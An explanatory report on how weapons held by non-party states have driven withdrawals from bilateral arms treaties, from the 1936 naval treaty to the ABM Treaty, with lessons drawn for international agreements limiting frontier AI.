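# Non-party arsenals as a reason to leave bilateral arms treaties, and what this means for AI agreements

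## How a non-party's weapons can undermine a two-party treaty

An arms control treaty between two states limits only those two states' weapons. Even if both comply, the treaty may lose its value to one of them because a third state that never signed is building up its own arsenal. The United States has given this reason, among others, for leaving two treaties with Russia, and it called for a deal that included China around the time a third treaty ended.

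The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. The United States left it in 2002. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and ended in 2019. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and expired in February 2026.

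The same difficulty has now come up for artificial intelligence. Several writers have proposed an AI limit, an agreed cap on the development of the most capable systems, usually set by the computing power used to train them. Some states might not sign. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a treaty between the NATO members and China, and assumes that some states outside it have a much smaller but not negligible ability to develop frontier AI. If those states advance while the signatories do not, the signatories face a choice much like the one the United States faced over missiles.

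The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules on how states make and end treaties, defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Any other state is a "third State" in the Convention and a non-party in this report, whether it refused to join or was never invited. *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* (Kirgis, 2001), a note for the American Society of International Law, defines a bilateral treaty as one in force for only two states. The number of parties became less clear after the Soviet collapse, because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also had a claim to succeed to Soviet treaties, but the ABM and INF treaties remained in substance bargains between the United States and Russia.

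Two parties cannot solve the problem by adding limits on the third state's weapons to their own treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent, and Article 35 requires that consent in writing. The non-party may therefore lawfully keep arming, and the parties have to decide what to do about their own obligations.

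### The lawful ways out

The simplest way to leave a treaty is to let it expire. New START had a term of ten years and could be extended by up to five more. The two governments agreed to the extension in February 2021, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The ABM and INF treaties had no end date, so a dissatisfied party had to act to end them.

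A party worried about a non-party's weapons could ask its treaty partner to change the treaty. Parties may amend a treaty by agreement, or end it at any time if all of them consent. The United States and the Soviet Union amended the ABM Treaty in 1974, cutting the number of permitted defence sites from two to one (Ackerman, 2002, *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*). Non-parties have almost no say in this. Kirgis thought a non-party could object to the ending of the ABM Treaty only by showing that the treaty was meant to benefit it, that it had relied on the treaty, and that it would suffer real harm, which he called highly unlikely.

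A party threatened by a third state's weapons can propose amending the treaty to permit the one response it needs and keep the rest, but its partner has to agree. The partner may not feel threatened by the third state, and a weapon acquired to counter that state can usually be used against the partner too. Bringing the third state into the treaty is harder still, because that state must also consent.

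If the partner refuses, a party can use the supreme-interests clause. Article XV of the INF Treaty, a typical version, lets each party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests (Reagan Library 1987). The party must give notice that includes a statement of those events. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice, and New START required three. The formula, which dates back to the partial test-ban treaty of 1963, is fairly standard in arms control and uncommon elsewhere, as Ackerman notes.

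Lawyers disagree about who judges whether events are extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal. They debated this in the summer of 2001, as the United States prepared to leave the ABM Treaty. Kirgis wrote that the words "if it decides" seemed to leave the matter to the withdrawing party alone, and that the treaty had no mechanism for reviewing its decision. David Sloss, who had worked on North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty while in the US government, agreed. He recalled that other states had put political pressure on North Korea, but that none had challenged its legal right to decide for itself what jeopardised its interests. André de Hoogh and Cédric van Assche replied that a court could rule on whether such events had occurred, since that is a question of applying a treaty's terms to facts. De Hoogh conceded that it would be hard to find a court with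 jurisdiction over the United States. The wording and the absence of a judge both favour Kirgis and Sloss. In practice, the clause restrains a government by making it wait before it leaves and state its reasons in writing.

A government can also announce in advance what it would consider sufficient grounds for withdrawal. In August 1995, while the comprehensive test ban was being negotiated, President Clinton said he would be prepared to withdraw if his advisers could no longer certify a critical type of American warhead as safe and reliable, according to an analysis of the treaty's withdrawal article on the Federation of American Scientists website. A government could similarly specify the size of a non-party's arsenal that would trigger withdrawal.

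The length of the notice period matters more when a state leaves because of a non-party, since the non-party keeps building during that period. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice for an AI treaty. That is about the shortest time in which anyone has yet built a frontier data centre, and a signatory bound for much longer could see a newcomer catch up before it was free to respond. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no non-signatory had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

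Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a state also cannot use a right of withdrawal to leave only part of a treaty, unless the treaty allows it or the parties agree to it. Without such an exception, a state that wants only to respond to a third country's missiles must release its treaty partner from every limit.

### A fundamental change of circumstances

General treaty law offers another ground for withdrawal, whether or not the treaty has an exit clause. Article 62 of the Convention lets a party withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, under two conditions. The original circumstances must have been "an essential basis of the consent of the parties", and the effect of the change must be "radically to transform the extent of obligations still ...".

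Judges have read this rule narrowly. The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1992 Hungary had tried to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. The treaty had no exit clause, so Hungary relied on general treaty law, citing, among other things, political upheaval, the project's falling profitability and new environmental knowledge. The Court held by eleven votes to four that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. It reasoned that the project might well be less profitable than in 1977, but not by enough to transform the parties' obligations, and that the environmental developments were not completely unforeseen. It added that the plea should be applied "only in exceptional cases".

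A third state's arsenal is a poor fit for this test. Suppose two states have banned a class of missile and a neighbour of one of them then builds a thousand. Keeping the ban is now more of a burden, but the ban covers exactly what it did before. Kirgis noted a possible way round this. The French text of Article 62 has *portée* where the English has "extent", and *portée* could also mean "impact", which is looser. The change must also have been unforeseen, which is a further obstacle. In New START's preamble, the parties express the aim of widening arms reductions into "a multilateral approach", so they can hardly have overlooked that other states had nuclear weapons.

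In May 2001, Kirgis thought President Bush was preparing to argue that changed circumstances justified leaving the ABM Treaty. By August, an American official was instead citing the treaty's own withdrawal clause, a much easier route, and the United States used it in December. Finke suggests that Article 62 would likely apply if a non-signatory had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. This seems doubtful under the International Court of Justice's reasoning, if only because people are already discussing the possibility before any such treaty exists. Negotiators who want non-party progress to be a ground for leaving would do better to write it into the treaty.

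### When the partner breaks the treaty

Under Article 60, a material breach of a bilateral treaty by one party entitles the other to end the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty without lawful ground or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In the Danube case, the Court held that only a breach of the treaty itself, by a state party to it, gives this right. A non-party has no obligations under the treaty and so cannot breach it. Its arsenal, however large, is therefore not a ground for ending or suspending the treaty under Article 60.

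The United States used both routes on 2 February 2019. It suspended its INF obligations immediately because of Russia's material breach, and separately gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the supreme-interests clause, according to *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2019). The notice cited Russian violations as the extraordinary events, but President Trump had also remarked that China was not bound by the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. The 2001 notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited other states' missile programmes and alleged no Russian breach. A government can therefore invoke a supreme-interests clause because of a treaty partner's violations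 or other states' weapons, and its notice may not give all its reasons.

### The choice as an inequality

A little arithmetic shows how the pieces fit together. The formula below is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a model from the literature. A party stays in the treaty while

R > s · c · x

Here R is the value to the state of its partner's restraint, x is the number of missiles the non-party has, c is the harm from each missile left unanswered, and s is the share of the threat that permitted alternatives cannot answer. A permitted alternative is a response the treaty still allows, such as ship-launched missiles under the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles but not ship-launched ones. The right-hand side is therefore the harm the treaty causes the state, since a state outside the treaty could answer the whole threat if it chose to. The four cases below use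 c = 0.02.

| Partner's restraint (R) | Share unanswered (s) | Non-party's missiles (x) | Cost of staying (s·c·x) | Result | Missiles at which the party leaves (R ÷ s·c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 8 | Stay | 1,250 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1,500 | 12 | Leave | 1,250 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1,500 | 6 | Stay | 2,500 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 4 | Leave | 750 |

In the first two rows the partner complies fully, and the party leaves only because the outside arsenal has grown by half. In the third row the outside arsenal is still 1,500 missiles, but the party stays because better alternatives, such as more missiles at sea, halve the unanswered share. In the last row the partner has started to cheat, so its restraint is worth 3 instead of 10. A smaller outside arsenal is then enough to make the party leave, even with the better alternatives. Both the cheating and the third state's missiles contribute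 to that exit, so an observer who blamed only one would be only partly right.

Even a small arsenal can undermine a treaty. A government that believes it cannot deter a particular state will assume far more harm from each of that state's missiles. If c, the harm per missile, is 2, ten missiles count as much as a thousand do when c is 0.02. This is roughly why American officials feared the small arsenals of what they called rogue states.

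The formula treats every missile as equally harmful and ignores the diplomatic damage of leaving. It also takes R as fixed, although the partner may be watching the same third state and may want to leave too. And it omits the fact that a government gains from leaving only if it then builds what the treaty barred. No government can measure these quantities, so two administrations with the same intelligence may assign very different values to R or s, and most of the argument over a real withdrawal is about those values.

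### Four questions for each case

The inequality suggests what to ask when a government says that a non-party's weapons forced it out of a treaty.

1. Had the outside arsenal grown? If x was much the same when the state signed, it cannot explain a change of mind, unless the government had come to fear each missile more.
2. Did the treaty bar the response that the state needed? If ships, aircraft or some permitted defence would have served, s was small, and the outside arsenal was a weak reason for leaving.
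3. Did anyone try amendment or wider membership? An amendment could have lowered s and a new member could have held down x, in either case without giving up the partner's restraint. A government that never made a serious offer of either may have wanted to be rid of the treaty anyway.
4. Would the state have left without its other motives? It may have lost faith in its partner's compliance, or disliked limits on its weapons as a matter of principle. The official notice is poor evidence here, because a government will choose the ground that is easiest to defend. It helps more to know whether officials wanted to leave before the outside arsenal became a worry, and what they built once they were free to.

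## How earlier treaties dealt with non-parties, 1936 to 1987

Governments knew about the problem of non-parties long before the United States left the ABM Treaty. From the 1930s to the 1980s, they tried writing limits that would rise if an outsider built beyond them, giving themselves a right to leave, and demanding compensation for the outsider's weapons. Sometimes they tolerated an outsider's unrestricted weapons because the outsider was still weak.

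### The escalator clause of 1936

Treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 capped the fleets of the main naval powers. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty two years later, and in January 1936 it walked out of the London conference on a successor. The United States, Britain and France signed a successor treaty without Japan that March. They wanted to keep limiting each other's battleships, but none of them would accept smaller ships than Japan's.

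Article 21 of the 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (reprinted on the naval history website NavWeaps) set a precedent by letting a party exceed its quota if building by a power outside the quotas threatened its security. The other parties could then increase theirs in proportion. In 1936 Britain decided to use the article for four cruisers. This quickly led Japan, at American suggestion, to say it was prepared to use the article too, to keep surplus submarines (*Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*).

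The new treaty, whose text is in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, capped battleship guns at 14 inches, rising automatically to 16 if any signatory of the Washington treaty had not accepted the cap by 1 April 1937. It also limited battleships to 35,000 tons, and for that limit the parties relied on the escalator clause, Article 25. If a non-party authorised, built or acquired a ship beyond the treaty's limits, each party could depart from them "if, and to the extent to which" its security required, so it could relax one limit and keep the rest. It had to tell the other parties exactly what it planned and why, and all of them would then consult to keep the departures small. After three months, unless they had agreed otherwise, every party could exceed the limits.

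The limit on gun size was the first to fail. In early 1937 the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, described a British plan to press Japan to accept it (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*). Britain would tell Japan that the other naval powers had agreed to 14 inches, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and that forcing them to escalate would bring down "the whole Treaty system". According to Hull, Japan replied that it opposed limits on types of ship without limits on numbers. Japan formally declined on 27 March, Anthony Eden told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1937), and the limit rose to 16 inches. The United States put 16-inch guns on its next battleships, while Britain, which had pushed hardest for the lower limit, kept the 14-inch guns it had already ordered for its own.

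Tonnage took longer, because Japan kept its construction secret. In February 1938 it refused to give Britain, France and the United States any information about its battleships, according to Hansard (1938). Hull wanted to escalate anyway, but admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938) that he had "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized Japanese ship. He thought the legal position would be safer under Article 26, on other changes of circumstances. A few days later he gave way and argued in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* that Japan's refusal left the parties no alternative but to accept the reports they had received. France objected that it could not establish for certain that Japan was building such ships, according to State Department records.

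The United States invoked the clause on 1 April 1938. *Navy Strength*, a New Zealand press report on Papers Past, says France would not follow unless another European power built ships over 35,000 tons. It also reports that Japanese naval circles said Japan would have to build bigger ships if the Americans did. But Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, five months earlier.

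Hull had at first wanted no upper limit. The British changed his mind, and in May he offered a choice between a limit of 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns and no limits for anyone. On 30 June 1938 Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol setting the 45,000-ton limit.

| | Original limit | Limit after escalation | Japan's *Yamato* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun calibre | 14 inches | 16 inches (April 1937) | 18 inches |
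| Battleship tonnage | 35,000 | 45,000 (June 1938) | more than 60,000 |

The escalator clause kept the parties talking and let them adjust in an orderly way, but it did little to slow the building of battleships. The limits on aircraft carriers and submarines stayed in place after the treaty was loosened, as did the duty to give four months' notice before laying a keel. Britain announced that it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, and Germany signed a parallel protocol, according to Hansard. Italy joined that December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). The new ceiling restrained the United States very little, since Hull had chosen it after a study of American needs. Germany was building the *Bismarck* at about 41,000 tons and declaring it at 35,000. Britain suspended the treaty when war broke out in September 1939, and Hull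 did the same for the United States a month later.

### The test ban and the right to leave

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it knowing that France, which had been testing since 1960, and China, which was close to its first bomb, might stay out. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, an overview with declassified records, call China's programme a central consideration in President Kennedy's pursuit of a ban.

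Kennedy's advisers hoped that a treaty would pressure China to stop developing nuclear weapons, and they considered joint military action with the Soviet Union if it did not. Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to explore the idea. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not respond to the hints and argued that China would show more restraint once it had the bomb.

An earlier American and British draft had explicitly covered weapons tests by non-parties. The American negotiator Arthur Dean explained it in Geneva on 28 August 1962 (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting*, 1962). A party could withdraw if it believed another party had broken the treaty. It could also withdraw if a non-party had tested a weapon, or if nobody could tell who had tested one, but only if it judged that the test jeopardised its security. Dean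 stressed that a non-party's test alone was not enough. The withdrawing party also had to request a conference and, if one met, explain its reasons there before giving notice. According to Bechhoefer's *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect* (1973), the whole procedure could take up to 120 days.

When the Moscow talks began in July 1963, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted no withdrawal clause. He argued that states had a sovereign right to leave anyway, and that advertising it would weaken the treaty in the public's eyes. Harriman needed a clause both to get the treaty through the Senate and because of China. According to *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, he told Gromyko that Washington would feel differently if Moscow could promise that China would join within a reasonable time or would not become a danger. Gromyko could promise neither. Harriman then asked for wording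 "broad enough to cover all our reservations, particularly testing by China", without naming any country.

Gromyko also had a reservation, and said Moscow would re-examine the situation if France kept testing. The British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, agreed with Gromyko that it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage. But both sides plainly had such cases in mind, and Hailsham thought it better to write them down. He also pointed out that without a notice period a party might leave suddenly.

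On 17 July Harriman called the clause "absolutely essential" and suggested that the United States could give up an article on peaceful nuclear explosions in return, according to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. The Soviet side then offered a clause that referred to "extraordinary circumstances", but Harriman objected that this could mean almost anything. He wanted the clause to refer to "any nuclear explosion" in the banned environments, and noted that a state outside the three could set one off. Gromyko refused because he thought any mention of explosions would implicitly accuse possible violators. He preferred broader language that would cover explosions without naming them, according to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*.

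Harriman settled the matter on 22 July by changing the English translation. The Russian text stayed the same, but "circumstances" became "events" and "contents" became "subject matter", according to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*. The phrase that the United States later used to leave the ABM and INF treaties thus came from a Soviet draft, and the Americans had wanted narrower wording.

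The final clause, printed in Hansard (1963), required three months' notice but no conference or statement of reasons. Later treaties, beginning with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, again required a party to state its reasons for leaving. Bechhoefer records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had insisted on a right to leave, and that critics in the Senate complained that this right reduced the parties' commitments almost to nothing.

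China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, was atmospheric. France tested in the atmosphere over the Pacific from 1966 to 1974, and China continued its atmospheric tests until 1980. Harriman and Gromyko had reserved their positions over such tests, yet neither superpower withdrew from the 1963 test ban treaty.

The superpowers most likely stayed in the treaty because it barely limited their response to China. Harriman had warned that a Chinese threat might force the United States to resume testing to improve its weapons, but it could do most of that testing underground. Burr and Montford note that underground tests became routine for both superpowers. The unanswered share of the threat, as used in the earlier inequality, was therefore close to zero. Staying in also had diplomatic value. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty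 to isolate China, and a superpower that left would have eased that isolation.

### Sentinel and China's expected missiles

China exploded a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and Americans turned their attention from its tests to the missiles it might build. On 18 September the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a light missile defence against a small Chinese attack. The system, soon named Sentinel, would cost about $5 billion. McNamara expected China to have its first intercontinental missiles in the early 1970s and a modest force by the middle of the decade. In the same speech he argued against a much larger defence aimed at the Soviet Union, because the Soviets would build more missiles to overwhelm it.

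McNamara made a weak case for his own project. He said that a Chinese attack would be suicidal, though China might miscalculate, and he found only "marginal grounds" for the light system. The Chinese threat was real, but it probably explains only a small part of the decision. The Joint Chiefs and many members of Congress wanted protection against Soviet missiles, and President Johnson faced an election the next year. At Glassboro in June 1967, Johnson had tried and failed to interest the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in limiting defences. A light system against Chinese missiles let Johnson build something without starting the larger arms race that McNamara feared.

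Five years later the United States signed the ABM Treaty, which barred the nationwide defence that Sentinel would have provided. By then the case for Sentinel had weakened further. China was developing missiles more slowly than McNamara had expected, and did not deploy one that could reach the continental United States until about 1981. Residents of several American cities had objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. In 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which gave priority to protecting missile silos, and in 1970 Congress declined to fund the additional sites meant for defence against China.

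Nixon was therefore giving up a defence against China that he had little prospect of building. In return he got limits on Soviet defences and, in a companion agreement, a freeze on Soviet missile launchers. If China advanced faster than expected, the United States could still use the treaty's withdrawal clause.

The Soviet Union also worried about China. In 1970 Soviet negotiators sounded out the Americans on joint action against a "provocative" attack by a third nuclear power, and this time Washington declined.

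### British and French forces

In the same talks, the Soviet Union also faced Britain and France, two non-parties that were allied with the United States and had their own nuclear missile submarines. The companion agreement of May 1972, known as the Interim Agreement, froze missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines and the United States up to 44.

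On 17 May, nine days before the signing, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said in a unilateral statement that the Soviet Union would accept that the United States and its NATO allies together had up to 50 such submarines with 800 launchers. That total included 41 American submarines with 656 launchers, which left 9 submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. The Soviet Union claimed the right to a matching increase if the allies exceeded the number of submarines they then had in service or under construction.

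The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied on 24 May that the United States did not accept these considerations as valid. Semenov repeated his statement on the day of the signing, and Smith repeated his rejection. A claim that one party makes and the other rejects does not change a treaty, so the Soviet Union could have acted on the claim only by breaking the agreement or leaving it. It did not have to do either, because the allies stayed within Semenov's number during the agreement's five-year term.

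The demand came back in the 1980s, in talks on medium-range missiles. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe to 162, his count of British and French missiles, if the United States deployed none of its own there. The Reagan administration refused, saying it could not bargain over other governments' forces, which it called independent deterrents of last resort. It also objected that a Soviet force equal to those of Britain and France would leave the United States with nothing to counter it. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived in Europe.

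Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the demand to count British and French forces when he met Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986, and the 1987 INF Treaty placed no limits on them. He gave up less than the long dispute might suggest, because the Soviet Union kept thousands of strategic warheads to deter Britain and France. The treaty also removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and in exchange Moscow was willing to accept two small arsenals outside the treaty.

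West Germany, another non-party, was more accommodating. It owned 72 shorter-range Pershing 1a missiles, for which the United States held the warheads, and the Soviet Union wanted the missiles eliminated. In August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to dismantle them once the two superpowers had eliminated their own. Because West Germany made this promise separately, the treaty could remain bilateral. This arrangement depended on an ally that wanted the treaty to succeed, and nobody could have expected a similar promise from Japan in 1936 or China in 1963.

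### Comparing the remedies

The escalator clause was the most precise of these remedies, because it let a party respond to a non-party's buildup and keep its other obligations. But it depended on knowing what the non-party was building, and Japan could refuse to disclose that. The clause also didn't keep the new limit close to the old one. A bigger battleship built to match Japan's could also be used against France, another party, so once one party raised its limit, the others wanted the same freedom. The new limit then became the figure that the most demanding party would accept.

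A government can use a right to leave without proving what the outsider has done, which makes the right more useful against a secretive outsider. The right also made the test ban easier for the Joint Chiefs and the Senate to accept, and no party to that treaty used it. The drawback is that a government facing a modest outside threat must either ignore the threat or leave the treaty and lose its partner's restraint.

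A state that demands compensation wants its treaty partner to accept unequal limits to offset weapons the partner does not control. The United States had no reason to agree, particularly because a larger Soviet arsenal would have threatened it as well as Britain and France. The Soviet demand delayed an agreement in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union gained nothing from it in the final text.

Leaving non-parties unconstrained worked best in 1963, 1972 and 1987, and the balance of forces explains this better than any treaty clause. In each case the parties were far stronger than the non-parties and had other weapons to deter them. In 1936, by contrast, Japan was nearly as strong a naval power as the parties, and no drafting could have made them comfortable with a limit that Japan ignored. None of the Cold War treaties specified how strong a non-party had to become before the parties should stop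 tolerating its exclusion, so each government had to judge that for itself.

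## Leaving the ABM Treaty over rogue-state missiles, 1998 to 2002

Before signing the ABM Treaty in 1972, the United States had planned to defend against missiles from China, which was not a party to the treaty. By the late 1990s, American attention had moved to North Korea, Iran and Iraq, three much weaker states, none of which had a missile that could reach the American mainland. Over the next four years, the United States asked Russia to amend the treaty because of these states, and then left it.

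### What the treaty allowed, and why

The ABM Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), barred the United States and the Soviet Union from deploying a nationwide missile defence or providing a base for one. Each could defend two small areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 amendment reduced this to one area. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States finished a site in North Dakota and closed it in 1976, after a few months of operation.

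Other rules made it hard for either side to disguise preparations for a bigger defence. Neither could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and neither could station missile defences abroad or give them to allies. Each side could have up to 15 test launchers, but only at agreed test ranges. The U.S. State Department (1972) explained to President Nixon that the ban on a "base" for a nationwide defence covered even radars built for other purposes if they could support such a defence.

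According to the treaty's preamble, limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country thinks it needs 200 warheads to reach their targets in order to deter an attack. If its rival has no defences, it needs 200 missiles that would survive a first strike. If the rival can shoot down 100, the country needs 300, and it will probably build more because it can't be sure how well the defences work. The rival then has a reason to add interceptors, whereas both countries could stop at 200 missiles if neither had defences.

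Opponents of the treaty replied that the Soviet Union had not behaved this way. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American institute that favours missile defence, quotes a senior Soviet military official who thought the treaty had allowed the Soviet Union to build a considerably larger offensive arsenal than it otherwise would have. The Soviets had avoided an expensive competition in a technology where the Americans led, and could spend the money on missiles. Both arsenals did grow for years after 1972, mainly because each side put several warheads on each missile, and deep cuts came only with the START I treaty of 1991. So the treaty did not stop the offensive race by itself, but this doesn't show that the race would have been slower if both sides had also been building defences.

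### The argument about warning time

In 1995 American intelligence agencies estimated that no country beyond the established nuclear powers would within 15 years acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. Critics complained that the agencies had played down foreign help to missile programmes and been unrealistic about the possible sale of complete missiles, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat*. Congress set up a nine-member commission, led by former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, to reassess the threat.

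In its *Executive Summary* (15 July 1998), the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States unanimously concluded that North Korea or Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. The United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. The commission gave three reasons for differing from the intelligence agencies. The new missile states did not need accurate, reliable or numerous missiles, so they could skip much of the testing that had slowed the superpowers. They could also get extensive help from abroad, and they had become better at hiding their work. The commission believed that North Korea had deployed the Nodong, a missile with a range of 1,300 km, long before the American government noticed.

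Warning time mattered for the treaty because defences take years to build. If a hostile state needs five years to build a missile and the United States finds out after three, two years remain, and the treaty's notice period would take up six months of that. A government that accepted the commission's findings could not safely wait until the missile appeared to decide whether to leave the treaty.

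The commission and the agencies disagreed less than the headlines suggested. The agencies had estimated what other states were likely to do, while the commission estimated how fast they could move once they had decided, so its five years had no fixed starting date. William Hartung of the World Policy Institute, a critic of missile defence, said in Democracy Now!'s *President Clinton Meets with Russian President Vladimir Putin* that Republicans had "rigged up" the report and that it exaggerated the North Korean threat. The membership counts against the charge of rigging, since the nine who signed included the physicist Richard Garwin, a prominent opponent of the national missile defence then under development. The commissioners also said they still disagreed about how to respond to the threat.

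Less than seven weeks later, on 31 August 1998, North Korea launched a Taepodong-1 rocket over Japan. North Korea said the rocket had put a satellite into orbit, but American analysts concluded that the attempt had failed. They had expected a two-stage missile, and were surprised by a third stage, which lets a rocket carry a small payload much further. The Taepodong-1 was too small to carry a nuclear warhead to the American mainland, but the surprise seemed to support the commission's view of how much the agencies could miss.

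In September 1999 the agencies issued a new estimate that the United States would probably face intercontinental missiles from North Korea and Iran by 2015, and possibly from Iraq. The estimate changed partly because the agencies now counted a missile from its first flight test instead of its deployment, and included missiles that could reach any of the 50 states, even if only the nearest parts of Alaska or Hawaii.

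Congress had already committed the United States to deploy a national defence against limited missile attack "as soon as is technologically possible". It did so in the National Missile Defense Act of July 1999, which passed both houses by large majorities. The ABM Treaty banned such a defence, so from then on the United States had to amend the treaty, leave it, or conclude that the technology was not ready.

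### Clinton's attempt to amend the treaty

President Clinton tried to amend the treaty. His administration planned to put 100 interceptors at a single site in Alaska, which it presented to Russia as a modest change. The number was within the treaty's limit, but the treaty allowed the United States a site only around Washington or a silo field, and it banned defending the whole country from any site. The United States would also have needed looser rules on radars and permission to use satellite sensors. The Congressional Budget Office later put the cost of the system at $23 to $25 billion up to 2015, according to Kile's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control* (2002), a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish research institute SIPRI.

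Russia refused, telling the American defence secretary, William Cohen, that it did not see an opportunity "to modify or update" the treaty at that time, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Kile describes a fear in Moscow that the American system would keep expanding while Russia's missile force kept shrinking for lack of money. Few people there thought that 100 interceptors could stop a Russian attack, but the radars and satellites for a small system could serve a larger one. The treaty's ban on a "base" for a nationwide defence had been meant to prevent this kind of expansion.

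On 4 June 2000 Clinton and Russia's new president, Vladimir Putin, met in Moscow. In the International Information Programs' *Joint Clinton-Putin Statement on Strategic Stability* (2000), they agreed that the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction was "a potentially significant change in the strategic situation". Clinton told reporters, in remarks published by the American Presidency Project, that they had also acknowledged that the treaty foresaw changes that might require an update. Putin had accepted the American premise about non-parties, at least on paper, but had not agreed to any particular remedy.

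Putin turned down a deal that would have combined an amendment to the treaty with further cuts in offensive weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business*, he preferred to see whether he could do better with Clinton's successor, but he did worse. Before the American election that November, Clinton had warned him that the Republicans were "against the ABM Treaty", according to a record released by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that obtains declassified documents.

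On 1 September 2000 Clinton announced that he would leave the decision on deployment to the next president. Two interception tests in a row had failed that year, and he said he lacked enough confidence in the technology to go ahead. An internal Pentagon review the month before had found the technology too immature for anyone to judge whether the system would work or when it would be ready. The deferral also spared Clinton from choosing between the treaty and the system Congress wanted.

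### Bush's plans and the talks with Putin

George W. Bush wanted a much larger missile defence than Clinton had wanted. In a campaign speech in September 1999, he promised to offer Russia amendments to the ABM Treaty and to withdraw promptly if Russia refused them. On 1 May 2001, as president, he said Russia was no longer an enemy and called for a new framework to replace the treaty. He wanted several layers of defence and saw particular advantages in hitting missiles soon after launch, while their engines were still burning. That usually means putting the interceptor close to the launch site, on a ship, an aircraft or a satellite.

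| | Treaty after 1974 | Clinton's plan | Bush's plans in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area defended | The capital or one silo field | The whole country | The whole country, forces abroad and allies |
| Interceptors | Up to 100 | 100 at first | No fixed number |
| Basing | Fixed, on land | Fixed, on land | Land, sea and air, possibly space |

A few amendments to the treaty could have allowed Clinton's system, but allowing everything Bush wanted to explore would probably have left little of the treaty in place.

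Bush and Putin first met in Ljubljana, Slovenia, on 16 June. Bush asked to "set aside" the treaty but gave no specifics about his defence plans, according to the Arms Control Association. In Genoa in July they agreed to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, and commentators began to expect Russia to accept a limited defence in return for deeper missile cuts. The Acronym Institute records that Putin told his cabinet the day after the Genoa meeting that there had been no breakthrough.

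The expert talks that summer went badly. Russian officials complained that the Americans would not say what they planned to build. American officials suspected Russia of stalling in the hope that cost and public opinion would shrink the programme. In August John Bolton, an American under-secretary of state, reportedly told Russian officials they had until November to join the United States in leaving the treaty. The White House denied that this was an ultimatum, but Bush said within days that he would withdraw at a time convenient to America.

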